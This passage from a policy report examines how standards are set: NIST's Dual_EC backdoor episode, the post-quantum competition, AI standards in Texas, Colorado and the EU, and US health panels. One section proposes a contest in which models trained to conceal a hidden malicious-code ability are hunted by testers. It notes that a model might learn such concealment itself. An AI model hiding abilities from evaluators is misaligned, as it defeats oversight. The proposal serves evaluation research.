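Encryption depends on secret keys that nobody can guess. A computer gathers a little true randomness, for instance from irregularities in its hardware, and a generator stretches it into as many random-looking numbers as the software needs. Anyone who can predict the generator's output can work out the keys without breaking the cipher.

Dual_EC_DRBG was one of four generators in NIST's Special Publication 800-90. It uses an elliptic curve, which for this purpose is a large set of points with a rule for adding them. Adding together *s* copies of a point multiplies it by *s*. The result is easy to compute, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer find *s* from the starting point and the result in a reasonable time.

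The standard fixed two public points, P and Q. The generator's secret state is a number *s*, and at each step it does two things:

- It computes *s*Q and outputs the horizontal coordinate of that point, without the first 16 bits.
- It computes *s*P and keeps the horizontal coordinate of that point as the next *s*.

Now suppose that an attacker knows a number *d* such that P = *d*Q.

1. The attacker sees one output and tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits, one of which gives the point *s*Q.
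2. The attacker multiplies that point by *d*. Since *d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P, the result is the point from which the generator takes its next state.
3. With the next state, the attacker can compute every later output, including secret keys.

About half of the possibilities in the first step do not correspond to any point on the curve, and a little more output is enough to identify the right one among the rest. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, presented the attack in *On the Possibility of a Back Door* at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They needed only 32 bytes of output in each of their tests.

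Shumow and Ferguson could prove that *d* existed, because every point on this curve except its zero is a multiple of every other, but they could not show that anyone knew it. A designer who multiplied P by a secret number to get Q could easily calculate *d*, while one who picked Q at random could not. Both methods produce an ordinary-looking point, and nobody knows how to calculate *d* from P and Q alone. So they made their own Q from a number they had chosen and showed that the attack worked on that. They said explicitly that they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door.

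Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen recount in *Dual EC* (2015) that they and others later used the same trick on four real software libraries that encrypt web connections, substituting their own points. A cluster of 16 processors needed at most a few seconds to break a connection protected by one version of BSAFE, a library sold by RSA Security, and about an hour for another version.

The designers could have removed the doubt by deriving Q from a published starting value with a function that nobody can reverse. Anyone could then have repeated the calculation and confirmed that Q did not come from a secret number.

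### How the generator got in and stayed in

NIST began writing new random number standards in 1998 with X9, a private committee that sets standards for the financial industry. The NSA contributed Dual_EC. In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, a consultant on the project, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. Anyone who held that private key could compute *d*. Johnson added that the NSA had rejected a safer way of generating Q and had told him not to discuss it publicly. Kelsey wrote ten years later that he had not seen why this mattered.

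By 2005 members of the X9 committee knew about the possible attack. The NSA said it had generated the points in a secure, classified way, and that it wanted existing devices using them to qualify for validation.

NIST published its own draft in December 2005. Within months, cryptographers in Norway and the Netherlands showed that the generator's output was slightly biased. The obvious remedy was to discard more bits of each output, which would also have made the back door impractical to use. NIST did not make this change and issued the final text in June 2006.

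NIST added an appendix explaining how users could generate their own points, but the text advised against doing so. The validation tests accepted only the original, suspect points, so a company that wanted a federal certificate had to include them.

After Shumow and Ferguson's talk, Schneier warned readers in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* not to use the generator. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone held the secret numbers and would not withdraw the generator. Dozens of commercial libraries offered it, though most cryptographers had assumed that nobody would use it. It was the default in RSA's BSAFE library, and Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that made it the default.

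On 5 September 2013 the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described an NSA programme to weaken commercial encryption and influence standards. The Times wrote that classified memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the flaw. Within days NIST (2013) advised everyone to stop using the generator and reopened the publication for comment. NIST (2014) removed it from a new draft the following April, and the final version without it came out in June 2015, nine years after the original.

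Nobody outside the NSA has produced *d*, so the case against the agency rests on the leaked memos and its conduct. Richard George, a former NSA technical director, said in 2014 that the agency had wanted the generator for its own use and expected nobody else to choose something so ugly and slow. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the agency paying a company to make the generator the default.

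A back door of this kind can also serve people other than its maker. In December 2015 the network-equipment company Juniper disclosed that someone had secretly altered its firewall software. Researchers found that Juniper had used Dual_EC with its own Q, and that the intruder had replaced that Q with another.

### The 2014 review

NIST asked its main advisory committee, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to find out what had gone wrong. The committee recruited seven experts, including Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA cipher, and executives from Google, Microsoft and Visa. Federal law on advisory committees prevented the seven from writing a joint report, so each wrote separately. Their findings appear in the committee's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014).

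Edward Felten of Princeton found that NIST had deferred to the NSA twice, over the bias and over the back door, and that either problem should have been enough to drop the generator. NIST had no elliptic curve expert on its staff at the time. In the notes on one of his drafts, Kelsey asked for somebody who understood the attacks to check his text and wrote "I'm really blowing smoke here." NIST staff told the reviewers that they should have asked whether to recommend an algorithm that could have a back door, rather than whether they thought it had one.

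Rivest counted "just a handful of cryptographers" at NIST and recommended at least two for each standard, or about 40 to begin with. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, concluded that NIST had been negligent but could not tell whether it had been complicit. The reviewers had little of the original correspondence, partly because the NSA was still deciding which of its exchanges with NIST could be released.

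By the definition used here, this looks like capture by another government agency rather than by industry. There is reason to think NIST would have decided differently on its own, since it had three other generators and accepted a biased one at the NSA's urging. The companies on the panel favored independence because they sell products abroad, and foreign customers will not buy encryption that they think the US government can read.

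The reviewers wanted NIST to keep listening to the NSA, which has more cryptographic expertise than anyone else. In the 1970s the NSA strengthened the internal design of the Data Encryption Standard against an attack that academics discovered only years later. It also had NIST shorten the cipher's key, which made the cipher easier to break. NIST needed enough staff of its own to tell good advice from bad.

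NIST (2015) responded that it had changed its processes and investments. The new rules, in the 2016 report on its process, commit it to:

- publishing every cryptographic standard or guideline as a draft first, with at least 30 days for comments on a special publication and 90 on a new FIPS;
- posting the comments and its responses, and explaining every substantive change;
- explaining where any constant in a new algorithm comes from;
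- naming another agency as the designer when its employees designed an algorithm, even if the law keeps their names secret.

These rules address most of what went wrong, but the law still requires NIST to consult the NSA, and technical staff from the two agencies meet monthly. NIST also promised to review the rules every five years. In May 2026, the latest news on its page *Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* was the 2016 release, so the review due in 2021 seems not to have produced a new edition.

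### The post-quantum competition

A large quantum computer could do the backward calculation whose difficulty protects elliptic curves, and could also break RSA. In December 2016 NIST invited cryptographers anywhere to submit replacements. It received 82 submissions from teams in 25 countries and accepted 69 as complete.

| Stage | Date | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| First round | December 2017 | 69 |
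| Second round | January 2019 | 26 |
| Third round | July 2020 | 7 finalists and 8 alternates |
| First selection | July 2022 | 4 chosen, 4 kept for further study |
| First standards | August 2024 | 3 |

NIST published the candidate designs and let anybody attack them. Researchers broke several within weeks. After each round, NIST published a report explaining why it had kept some candidates and dropped others. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2017) lists six conferences on the project between April 2018 and September 2025.

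Two of the breaks came very late, and neither of the broken schemes became a standard. In February 2022 Ward Beullens, then at IBM, showed that he could recover a secret key for the smallest version of Rainbow, one of the seven finalists, in a weekend on a laptop. That July, weeks after NIST had kept SIKE for further study, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core.

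The three standards NIST (2024) released in August 2024 are FIPS, so they bind agencies directly. In March 2025 NIST chose a fifth algorithm, HQC, as a backup based on different mathematics from the main encryption standard. In October 2026, almost two years after the draft, it published *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (2026), by Moody, Perlner and colleagues. According to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026), NIST will deprecate, or officially discourage, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography after 2030.

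That document is an internal report, and NIST does not use internal reports to specify algorithms. The pressure on agencies comes from an executive order and an OMB memo, M-26-15, which direct them to move their most sensitive systems first. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) gives 2031 as the deadline for the transition, 15 years after the call for submissions.

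### Did openness make the difference?

NIST held a public workshop on SP 800-90, published a draft and received sound criticism, and the 2007 warning was also public. The X9 committee's drafts were harder to get, but outsiders still found both flaws. However, they had no way to make NIST act on them. NIST in effect asked the critics to prove that somebody held *d*, which was impossible, and it had no duty to explain why it kept the generator.

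In the competition, designers had to convince everyone else that their candidates were secure. A published attack could eliminate a candidate whatever its designer's intentions, and rival teams had a strong incentive to look for one, so an agency trying to insert a back door would have had to hide it from all of them.

That protection has limits. The idea behind SIKE dated from 2011, and the attack that broke it used a theorem from 1997, but nobody publicly connected the two for over a decade. If an intelligence agency had done so first, the competition would not have revealed it. Openness did not end the suspicion either. Daniel Bernstein, a co-author of *Dual EC* and a designer of several candidates, sued NIST in 2022 for records of its dealings with the NSA. He also argues that NIST overestimated the strength of the smallest version of Kyber, the encryption algorithm it chose. NIST disagrees.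 Bernstein has an interest because he backed rival designs, but other cryptographers can check both sides' calculations, whereas they could not check how Q was chosen.

The competition took seven years and eight months from the call to the first standards, while SP 800-90 went from NIST's draft to publication in six months. But the quick method left a bad recommendation in place for seven years and badly damaged NIST's reputation. NIST already knew a better method, having chosen its main cipher, AES, through an open competition that ended in 2001. Competitions take a lot of staff time, so NIST does not run one for every guideline. Preneel suggested a lighter version for less important texts.

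### What AI guidance can borrow

The easiest lesson to apply is that guidelines should explain their numbers. If an AI guideline sets a pass mark of 5 per cent, the body that wrote it should publish how it chose that figure, so that others can repeat the reasoning. This will be difficult for the classified cyberattack tests that the NSA is helping to build. There are good reasons to keep such tests secret, but a company whose model exceeds the threshold will have to trust the agency, much as NIST did when the NSA said it had generated the random number generator's points in a classified way. At the least, a second body with its own experts should be able to see the tests and disagree.

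NIST's AI testing centre could also adopt the cryptographers' rule of publishing comments, since it does not plan to publish the replies to its draft on benchmark tests. When a guideline permits alternatives, buyers and testers should accept them. Otherwise the alternatives will be as useless as the appendix on generating one's own points.

The competition itself is much harder to copy. Everyone attacking SIKE had the same fixed design, and once the attack was public, anyone with a computer could run it and recover the key. Outsiders rarely have that kind of access to an AI developer's best model. If testers cannot get a model to help make a biological weapon, the model may lack the ability, or they may not have found the right way to ask. Cryptographers cannot prove that most ciphers are safe either, but years of failed attacks by hundreds of people are better evidence than a few weeks of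 testing by a small team.

Some claims about AI can be tested in public, much as ciphers are. If a developer claims that its safeguards block a certain kind of request, one person who gets around them can show others how, so contests to break safeguards can expose a false claim. Tests of what a model can do are different, because publishing the questions lets developers train their models on the answers.

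Time is the other obstacle. Z.ai released a new model after 59 days, and a developer that kept up that pace would release about 47 models in the time NIST took to produce its first post-quantum standards. Cryptographers could work slowly because they started long before anyone had a quantum computer big enough to threaten RSA.

A short competition over test methods might still be feasible. NIST could train a set of small models, give some of them a hidden ability, such as writing a certain type of malicious code, and teach them to conceal it. Teams would submit methods for finding the ability without knowing which models had it. Because NIST would know the right answers, the results would be almost as easy to check as a claim to have broken a cipher, and it could repeat the contest every year with new models. A poor result would be reason enough to keep a method out of a guideline, but a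 method that did well might still fail on a much larger model that had learned to hide an ability by itself.

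## Private standards committees and the laws that cite them

Private committees write many of the standards that companies and governments use for AI, and most committee members work for companies with a stake in the result. The committees cannot make anyone follow a standard, but legislatures, agencies and customers can by citing it. Some of these citations cover future editions.

### How a committee writes a standard

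The best-known AI standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. It covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. The organisation must adopt an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, justify leaving out any of the listed controls, and audit itself regularly. An outside firm can then certify the organisation. The certificate shows that the organisation has a working procedure, but not that any model is safe, because the standard sets no test scores and the organisation decides how much risk to accept. The organisation also chooses and pays its certifier, as developers do with California's verifiers.

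SC 42, a joint subcommittee, wrote the standard. Each participating country has one vote, and a draft passes if two-thirds of those voting approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. A national mirror committee, INCITS/AI, decides how the United States votes. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association of technology companies, runs the secretariat of INCITS, the mirror committee's parent body. Any affected American organisation can join the mirror committee if it pays the fee.

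The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the private non-profit that represents the United States in ISO, accredits INCITS. ANSI's *Essential Requirements* define consensus as substantial agreement among the affected interests, which takes more than a simple majority but not unanimity. The committee must consider every written objection and try to resolve it, and a losing member can appeal.

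ANSI also requires committees to balance their members across interest categories, typically producers, users and general interest. By ANSI's traditional measure, no category may hold a majority of the seats, or more than a third if the standard concerns safety. On a committee of 30, that allows 15 producers for an ordinary standard but only 10 for a safety standard, so it matters whether an AI standard counts as a safety standard. But a bank that buys AI software is a user, and a consulting firm may count as general interest, so a committee could meet the test with no member representing the people whose loan applications the software rejects.

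*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a private association that publishes the National Electrical Code, which many states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 the association voted on whether to allow plastic conduit, a rival to steel pipe for electrical wiring. Steel companies recruited 230 people to join, paid their way to the meeting and told them how to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies had not broken the association's rules, but the Supreme Court held that they were not immune from antitrust law, and the maker of plastic conduit kept its damages. This meets the test for capture set out earlier, since the proposal would have passed without the recruits.

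### Who pays for the time

Committees do not pay their members, whose employers usually cover their salaries, fees and travel. A member who joins a two-hour call in 46 weeks of the year and attends three week-long meetings spends 212 hours, or more than five working weeks, before reading a draft. A large developer can spare several engineers for this and has a commercial reason to do so. A civil rights group with ten employees would need half of one person's working year to take part in five committees.

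Money affects who attends even where anyone may join. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, reported in *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) that the time required and the obscurity of the process kept civil society groups away. ANSI tells committees to seek out missing interests but does not pay for them to attend. Companies may also have good reasons to send people, because an engineer who has built a monitoring system knows which requirements are workable.

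### Why federal agencies prefer private standards

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use standards from private consensus bodies instead of writing their own, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. OMB Circular A-119, last revised in 2016, explains how. A body qualifies if it is open and balanced, follows due process, hears appeals and decides by consensus. An agency that writes its own standard when a suitable private one exists must report its reasons. The circular also encourages federal employees to join the committees, so some members are not paid by industry.

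If the Department of Veterans Affairs wanted to regulate how its software suppliers manage AI, it would have to consider ISO/IEC 42001 before drafting anything. If it adopted the standard, suppliers would be bound by regulation or contract. Requiring agencies to consider existing standards saves them work and spares companies from meeting several versions of the same requirement. But an agency often first sees a text after the committee has settled its main choices, and readers may have to buy a document that the law requires them to follow.

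### The safe harbours in Texas and Colorado

Texas gives outside frameworks a narrow role. The Texas Legislature's 2025 act protects a defendant from liability if it discovers a violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the "most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile, a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework that covers systems such as chatbots. The act also accepts other nationally or internationally recognised frameworks, so ISO/IEC 42001 probably qualifies. Companies may seldom use the defence, because many of the act's prohibitions apply only to people who intend the harm, and an internal review rarely uncovers intent that the company didn't already know about. The defence matters more for duties that someone can breach unintentionally.

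Colorado's 2024 act relied on frameworks much more heavily. It named ISO/IEC 42001 and the latest version of NIST's framework, and a company that followed either could use that to show general care or to defend itself over a violation it had found and fixed. These provisions did not take effect. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* reports that a federal magistrate judge blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026, after x.AI sued and the Justice Department sided with it. Legislators took up a replacement on 1 May and passed it on 12 May, according to Digital Policy Alert.

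The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, names no outside framework. It applies from 1 January 2027 to automated tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care, education and public services:

- Developers must tell the businesses that use a tool about its intended uses, training data and known limits, and notify them of material updates.
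- Those businesses must tell people that they use the tool and, within 30 days of an adverse decision, explain the tool's part in it.
- People can ask for correction of wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, for a human to reconsider the decision.

Complying with Colorado's new AI law is no defence under any other law. The new law drops the duty of care and the yearly impact assessments, and penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Without a duty of care, Colorado had less need of a framework to show what care required. The Attorney General must fill in the details by regulation, after written comments and at least one public hearing, so a state official now holds the power that the 2024 act shared with NIST and ISO. The legislature provided $46,190 for rulemaking and enforcement, which it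 expected to take 0.4 of one additional employee.

### Which edition does the law mean?

A law that cites an outside text can fix one edition (static incorporation) or adopt later ones as they appear (dynamic incorporation). A static reference becomes outdated; for decades, federal workplace-safety rules required new overhead cranes to meet a 1967 standard. Dynamic incorporation keeps the law current but lets the outside body change it without a vote.

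Federal agencies must use static references in regulations. The Office of the Federal Register approves a particular edition, and its rules exclude later amendments, so an agency must amend its regulation to adopt a newer edition. Congress has more freedom. In *United States v. Sharpnack* (1958), the Supreme Court upheld a statute that applies each state's criminal law to federal land within it, including crimes the state creates later. The Court saw this as Congress's own continuing decision to follow local law.

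State courts have been stricter, particularly with private texts. In *State v. Crawford* (1919), the Kansas Supreme Court refused to enforce a statute requiring electrical work to follow the National Electrical Code, because the legislature could have copied the rules into a statute but could not let a private body write Kansas law. *Texas Boll Weevil Eradication Foundation v. Lewellen* (1997) concerned a private foundation that taxed cotton growers to fight an insect. In that case the Texas Supreme Court set out eight factors for judging delegations to private bodies, including whether a public body reviews the private decisions, whether the decision-makers have a financial interest, and whether they can impose penalties.

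*Taylor v. SmithKline Beecham* (2003) is closer to the AI safe harbours. Michigan law at the time shielded drug makers from most injury lawsuits if the FDA had approved the drug. Patients argued that this handed state lawmaking to a federal agency. The Michigan Supreme Court disagreed because the FDA approved drugs for its own reasons, and the state only attached a legal consequence to its approvals. NIST likewise wrote its framework for general use before any state cited it, and companies can ignore it without breaking the law. The Texas safe harbour would therefore probably survive a challenge, although the court's reasoning is weaker where a private committee knows its next edition will decide who is liable.

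Suppose a Texas hospital group manages its AI under the July 2024 edition of NIST's profile. Texas requires health providers to tell patients when they use AI in treatment. On 1 March 2027 NIST publishes a new edition, which adds steps for AI agents and deletes some on bias. On 1 April the group's internal review finds that it failed to tell ten patients. If a court counted each patient as a separate violation that could not be cured, the penalties would total between $800,000 and $2 million. Whether the group has a defence depends on how the legislature cited the profile.

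| Wording of the law | Edition that counts on 1 April | Is the group protected? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The July 2024 edition" | 2024 | Yes | Protects firms that ignore agents |
| "The most recent version" (the actual Texas wording) | Probably 2027 | Only if its old practices substantially comply | No time to adapt, and no Texan voted on the change |
| "The edition a state agency has adopted after public comment" | 2024, until the agency acts | Yes | The agency needs staff and several months |

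The Texas act does not specify whether the edition must be the most recent at the time of the violation, the discovery or the trial, and it allows no transition period. The group could rely on ISO/IEC 42001 instead, but only if it was already following that standard. A legislature could solve most of this problem by continuing to accept the previous edition for a year after a revision.

The revision in the example is invented, but NIST is already revising the main framework, and the White House ordered deletions from it in 2025, as NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) notes. The original took 18 months and drew on more than 240 organisations, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. If NIST made the same changes to the profile, a change the president wanted would alter a legal defence in Texas without a decision by any Texas official.

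Changing a document's title can cause trouble when a law cites it by name. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that President Trump's order to use the term "super intelligence" in federal documents leaves state laws unchanged. The Texas act cites the profile by its full title, which includes "Artificial Intelligence" twice. If NIST renamed the next edition, a defendant relying on it would have to persuade a judge that it was a version of the same document. The defendant would probably succeed, but companies would prefer to avoid the dispute.

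### How much a private body may decide

The Constitution limits the power Congress can give private bodies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and a majority of miners set hours and wages for the whole industry. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a revised scheme in which boards of producers proposed coal prices and a federal commission decided.

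In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court applied this distinction to telephone subsidies. Telecommunications companies pay into a fund that supports service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the rate they pay every quarter, relying on a private non-profit, the Universal Service Administrative Company, to estimate the fund's costs and the companies' revenue. The non-profit's board includes people from the industry and from groups that benefit from the fund. The proposed rate takes effect if the FCC does nothing within 14 days of publishing it.

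An appeals court had found the arrangement unconstitutional, partly because the FCC seemed to approve whatever the company sent. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 6–3. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the company only advises. The FCC appoints its board, can revise its estimates and hears appeals against its decisions, and the company may not make policy or interpret unclear rules. The Court also found that Congress had given the FCC enough direction about the size and purpose of the fund.

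A federal AI regulator could use a private committee in much the same way. The committee might propose a new test or pass mark each quarter, which the regulator could change after hearing objections. A law that made the committee's figure compulsory without review would be more like the one in *Carter Coal*. The ruling requires little in practice, though. A regulator that lets a proposal take effect after 14 days keeps the legal power to refuse it, but without its own experts it may not know when to do so. The ruling also concerns only the federal Constitution, so Texas courts would still apply their eight factors to a Texas law.

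### Europe's test of speed and balance

The European Union has relied on a private committee for the details of a binding AI law. Its AI Act sets fairly general requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Companies are presumed to comply if they follow a harmonised standard, which is one that the European Commission requested and then cited in the EU's official journal. The Commission asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality and human oversight. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, missed its original deadline of 30 April 2025 and a later one in August 2025. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC allowed it to skip the final vote on drafts that national members had already approved at the public consultation stage, and aimed to finish the standards by the end of 2026.

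The duties were supposed to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed starting them only after standards or similar support were available, subject to a final deadline. A slow committee could then have postponed the duties until that deadline. The regulation that the EU adopted in 2026 instead sets fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI built into products (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). A committee that was months late therefore contributed to a 16-month delay in legal protection, though industry and several governments also wanted lighter rules. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the act itself too demanding and thinks the EU merely bought time.

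Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, reported in *Bias baked in* (January 2025) that 55 per cent of the 143 JTC 21 members it identified worked for companies or consultancies, and only 9 per cent came from civil society. Almost a quarter of the corporate members were from American companies. The Observatory argued that the Commission had left decisions about fundamental rights to the firms the law regulates.

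CEN and CENELEC answer this kind of criticism by pointing to their procedure. Individuals contribute expertise, but national standards bodies cast the votes, and each must consult all interested groups in its country. Anyone can comment on a draft during public consultation. European groups representing consumers, trade unions and small businesses can also attend meetings with EU funding, but they cannot vote.

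The reply is right that a headcount does not measure votes, but a national body may hear mostly from companies that can afford to take part. The headcount shows who could have influenced the drafts, not whether they did. One piece of evidence counts against capture. JTC 21 did not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001 for the act's rules on quality management, which would have suited companies that already held certificates. The Commission's own researchers had found that international standards dealt mainly with risks to the organisation, whereas the act protects people's health, safety and rights. Because the Commission is a public body with its own experts, it could see what was missing and insist on something else.

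Outsiders still have trouble following the development of EU standards for AI. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to all European standard-setting, including firmer deadlines and wider use of specifications from other organisations. It wants to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four, as The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports. ChatGPT was released about four years before the proposal. The proposal would also clarify when the Commission can issue its own "common specifications" because a standard is not ready. That power gives a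 committee a reason to finish, since companies would generally rather follow a text they helped to write. If the Commission had to use it for AI, it would need enough specialists to write requirements that engineers could follow, and would be hiring them from the same companies that staff JTC 21.

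## Health panels whose recommendations have legal force

Since 2010 American insurers have had to pay for health services that two federal panels recommend, including any the panels add later. The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force grades screenings, counselling and preventive drugs, and the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) recommends vaccines. Both panels are government bodies, so they avoid the objection to private lawmaking that courts in Kansas and Texas have raised. But the health secretary appoints their members. Since June 2025 Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. has dismissed everyone on ACIP and filled half the seats on the task force.

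### From a grade to a duty on insurers

The task force dates from 1984, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) set it up, and for 26 years it could only advise. According to the Supreme Court's *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.* (2025), the task force gives a service an A if it is highly certain of a substantial net benefit, and a B if it is at least moderately certain of a moderate one. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required most health insurers and employers' health plans to cover every A and B service at no cost to the patient. By 2025 more than 40 services qualified, including cancer screenings, statins and physical therapy that helps older people avoid falls. An employer's plan that doesn't comply can owe a federal tax of $100 a day for each person affected.

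The duty begins only after an interval of at least a year, set by the health secretary. Insurers may choose whether to cover services with lower grades.

The act treats vaccines similarly, requiring insurers to cover those with a recommendation "in effect" from ACIP. Under an HHS regulation, a recommendation takes effect only when the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) adopts it. ACIP's recommendations also help to determine what Medicaid, veterans' health care and a programme for low-income children provide. The resulting CDC schedule also affects who can sue whom, as Judge Brian Murphy notes in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The federal programme that compensates people for vaccine injuries, and so shields doctors from lawsuits, covers only vaccines that the CDC recommends for routine use in children or pregnant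 women.

### How the panels keep up

The task force has 16 unpaid members, mostly professors and practising doctors, who serve staggered four-year terms. HHS staff support them, and research centres at universities and health systems review the evidence under contract. The task force publishes a research plan and later a draft recommendation, takes public comments on both, and votes on the final text. It aims to revisit each topic about every five years, and a review often takes about three years. The latest review of breast cancer screening ran from a draft plan in early 2021 to a final recommendation in April 2024.

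In May 2018 the American Cancer Society advised people to start screening for colorectal cancer at 45 instead of 50, because the disease was becoming more common among younger adults. The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force proposed the same change in October 2020 and adopted it in May 2021. Health plans that run on the calendar year had to cover the earlier screening from January 2023, four years and seven months after the society's advice.

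ACIP can move much faster because manufacturers' trials supply most of the evidence and because its working groups study a vaccine before the FDA approves it. The full committee normally meets three times a year, and the CDC updates its schedules annually. In December 2020 ACIP recommended Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine the day after the FDA authorized it. Congress had already shortened the time insurers had to start covering COVID-19 vaccines from a year to 15 business days.

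For an AI panel too, judging one product would probably differ from reviewing a whole field. The usual one-year interval would be a serious handicap because AI changes so fast.

Task force members must disclose outside interests related to the topics under review, and a member with a serious conflict may not take part in the discussion or vote. ACIP members must disclose their outside interests publicly and abstain from votes that affect those interests.

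### Why the Supreme Court upheld the task force

Braidwood Management, a Texas company, objected to covering some of the recommended services free of charge. It argued that the task force's members had so much power that the Constitution required the president to nominate them and the Senate to confirm them. Two lower courts agreed. The Biden administration appealed, the Trump administration took over the case, and the Supreme Court ruled for the government 6–3 on 27 June 2025.

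Justice Kavanaugh reasoned that because an A or B grade binds insurers, task force members exercise significant government authority and are "officers" of the United States, which they were not before 2010. The Constitution lets a department head appoint "inferior" officers, whose work a Senate-confirmed official directs and supervises. The Court therefore had to decide whether the secretary supervised the task force closely enough for its members to be inferior officers.

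The Court found that the secretary supervises the task force in two ways. First, the secretary can remove members at any time, because the power to appoint normally includes the power to remove and no statute limits it here. Second, the secretary can review and block a recommendation, because statutes put the secretary in charge of the Public Health Service, which includes the task force.

If the task force gives a new screening test a B grade in March 2027, insurers will not have to cover it until March 2028 at the earliest. Before then, the secretary can ask the members to withdraw the grade, replace those who refuse, and ask the new panel to rescind it. The secretary can also direct that the grade not take effect, or issue a regulation requiring the secretary's approval before any grade takes effect.

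Braidwood pointed out that the statute calls the task force "independent" and says its members should be free of political pressure "to the extent practicable". The Court read "independent" mainly to mean that members should not serve the universities, hospitals and professional associations they come from. It reasoned that Congress expected some political pressure because it included the words "to the extent practicable". Even on a broader reading, members would be free of that pressure only while drafting a recommendation, and the secretary could still block the result.

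The ruling preserved free coverage of dozens of services, but only because a political appointee could control the panel. If the members had been free from both removal and review, the Court would almost certainly have required Senate confirmation, which is slow. Kavanaugh also suggested that a secretary could sometimes get a favourable grade by replacing members who would not give one.

Under this reasoning, Congress could instead give an AI panel binding powers and its members fixed terms, as long as a Senate-confirmed official could overrule them. That official would have to reject a decision openly rather than quietly change the membership. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Court had treated patent judges as inferior officers because a superior could review their decisions, although the superior could dismiss them only for cause. Congress already protects members of some research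 ethics boards in the Public Health Service from dismissal without good cause. The Court has become more sceptical of limits on dismissal in recent years, so such a law might still face a challenge.

### The task force after the ruling

HHS left the task force idle for more than a year. *US seeks new nominees for key preventive health panel* (Beasley, 2026) reported in April that HHS had cancelled three meetings in a row and had not filled five seats whose terms expired in December. In letters dated 11 May, Kennedy dismissed the panel's two leaders, John Wong of Tufts University and Esa Davis of the University of Maryland.

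The letters called the decision administrative and unrelated to performance, according to Huang (2026). They said it would "avoid uncertainty that could jeopardize the validity of future task force actions" (Huynh, 2026, *RFK Jr. Fires Two Leaders Of Major U.S. Health Task Force*). In testimony to Congress the month before, Kennedy had called the panel "lackadaisical and negligent for 20 years" and promised more frequent meetings and new members with a clear mission.

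The American Medical Association urged HHS to restore its established, transparent way of choosing members with expertise in preventive medicine and primary care, according to the College of American Pathologists' *HHS removes leaders of Preventive Services Task Force* (2026). Kennedy had some grounds for complaining that the panel was slow, since its reviews take a long time, but his own department had cancelled its meetings. The task force issued fewer recommendations in 2025 and did not publish its required annual report to Congress on evidence gaps, according to AJMC (2026).

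On 17 September Kennedy appointed eight new members (HHS, *Secretary Kennedy Announces New Appointments to U.S. Preventive Services Task Force*, 2026). A lawsuit over the dismissals would have little chance of succeeding because the Supreme Court has said that the secretary can remove members at will.

### The replacement of ACIP

Kennedy acted more abruptly with the vaccine committee, dismissing all 17 members on 9 June 2025 and beginning to name replacements two days later. He wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that conflicts of interest plagued the committee and that it had become a rubber stamp for vaccines. He added that without the dismissals the Trump administration could not have appointed a majority until 2028.

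Kennedy described conflicts of interest on ACIP, but by 2024 members reported too few to be a good reason for change. Genevieve Kanter and her colleagues found in a study published in the journal *JAMA* in August 2025 that the share of members reporting a conflict had fallen from about 43 per cent in 2000 to 5 per cent in 2024, or about one person on a committee of 17. HHS could have removed that member or barred them from particular votes.

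In September 2025 the new committee voted to replace the routine recommendation of COVID-19 vaccines with one that leaves the choice to patients and their doctors. In December it voted 8 to 3 to make the hepatitis B vaccine an individual decision for babies whose mothers test negative for the virus.

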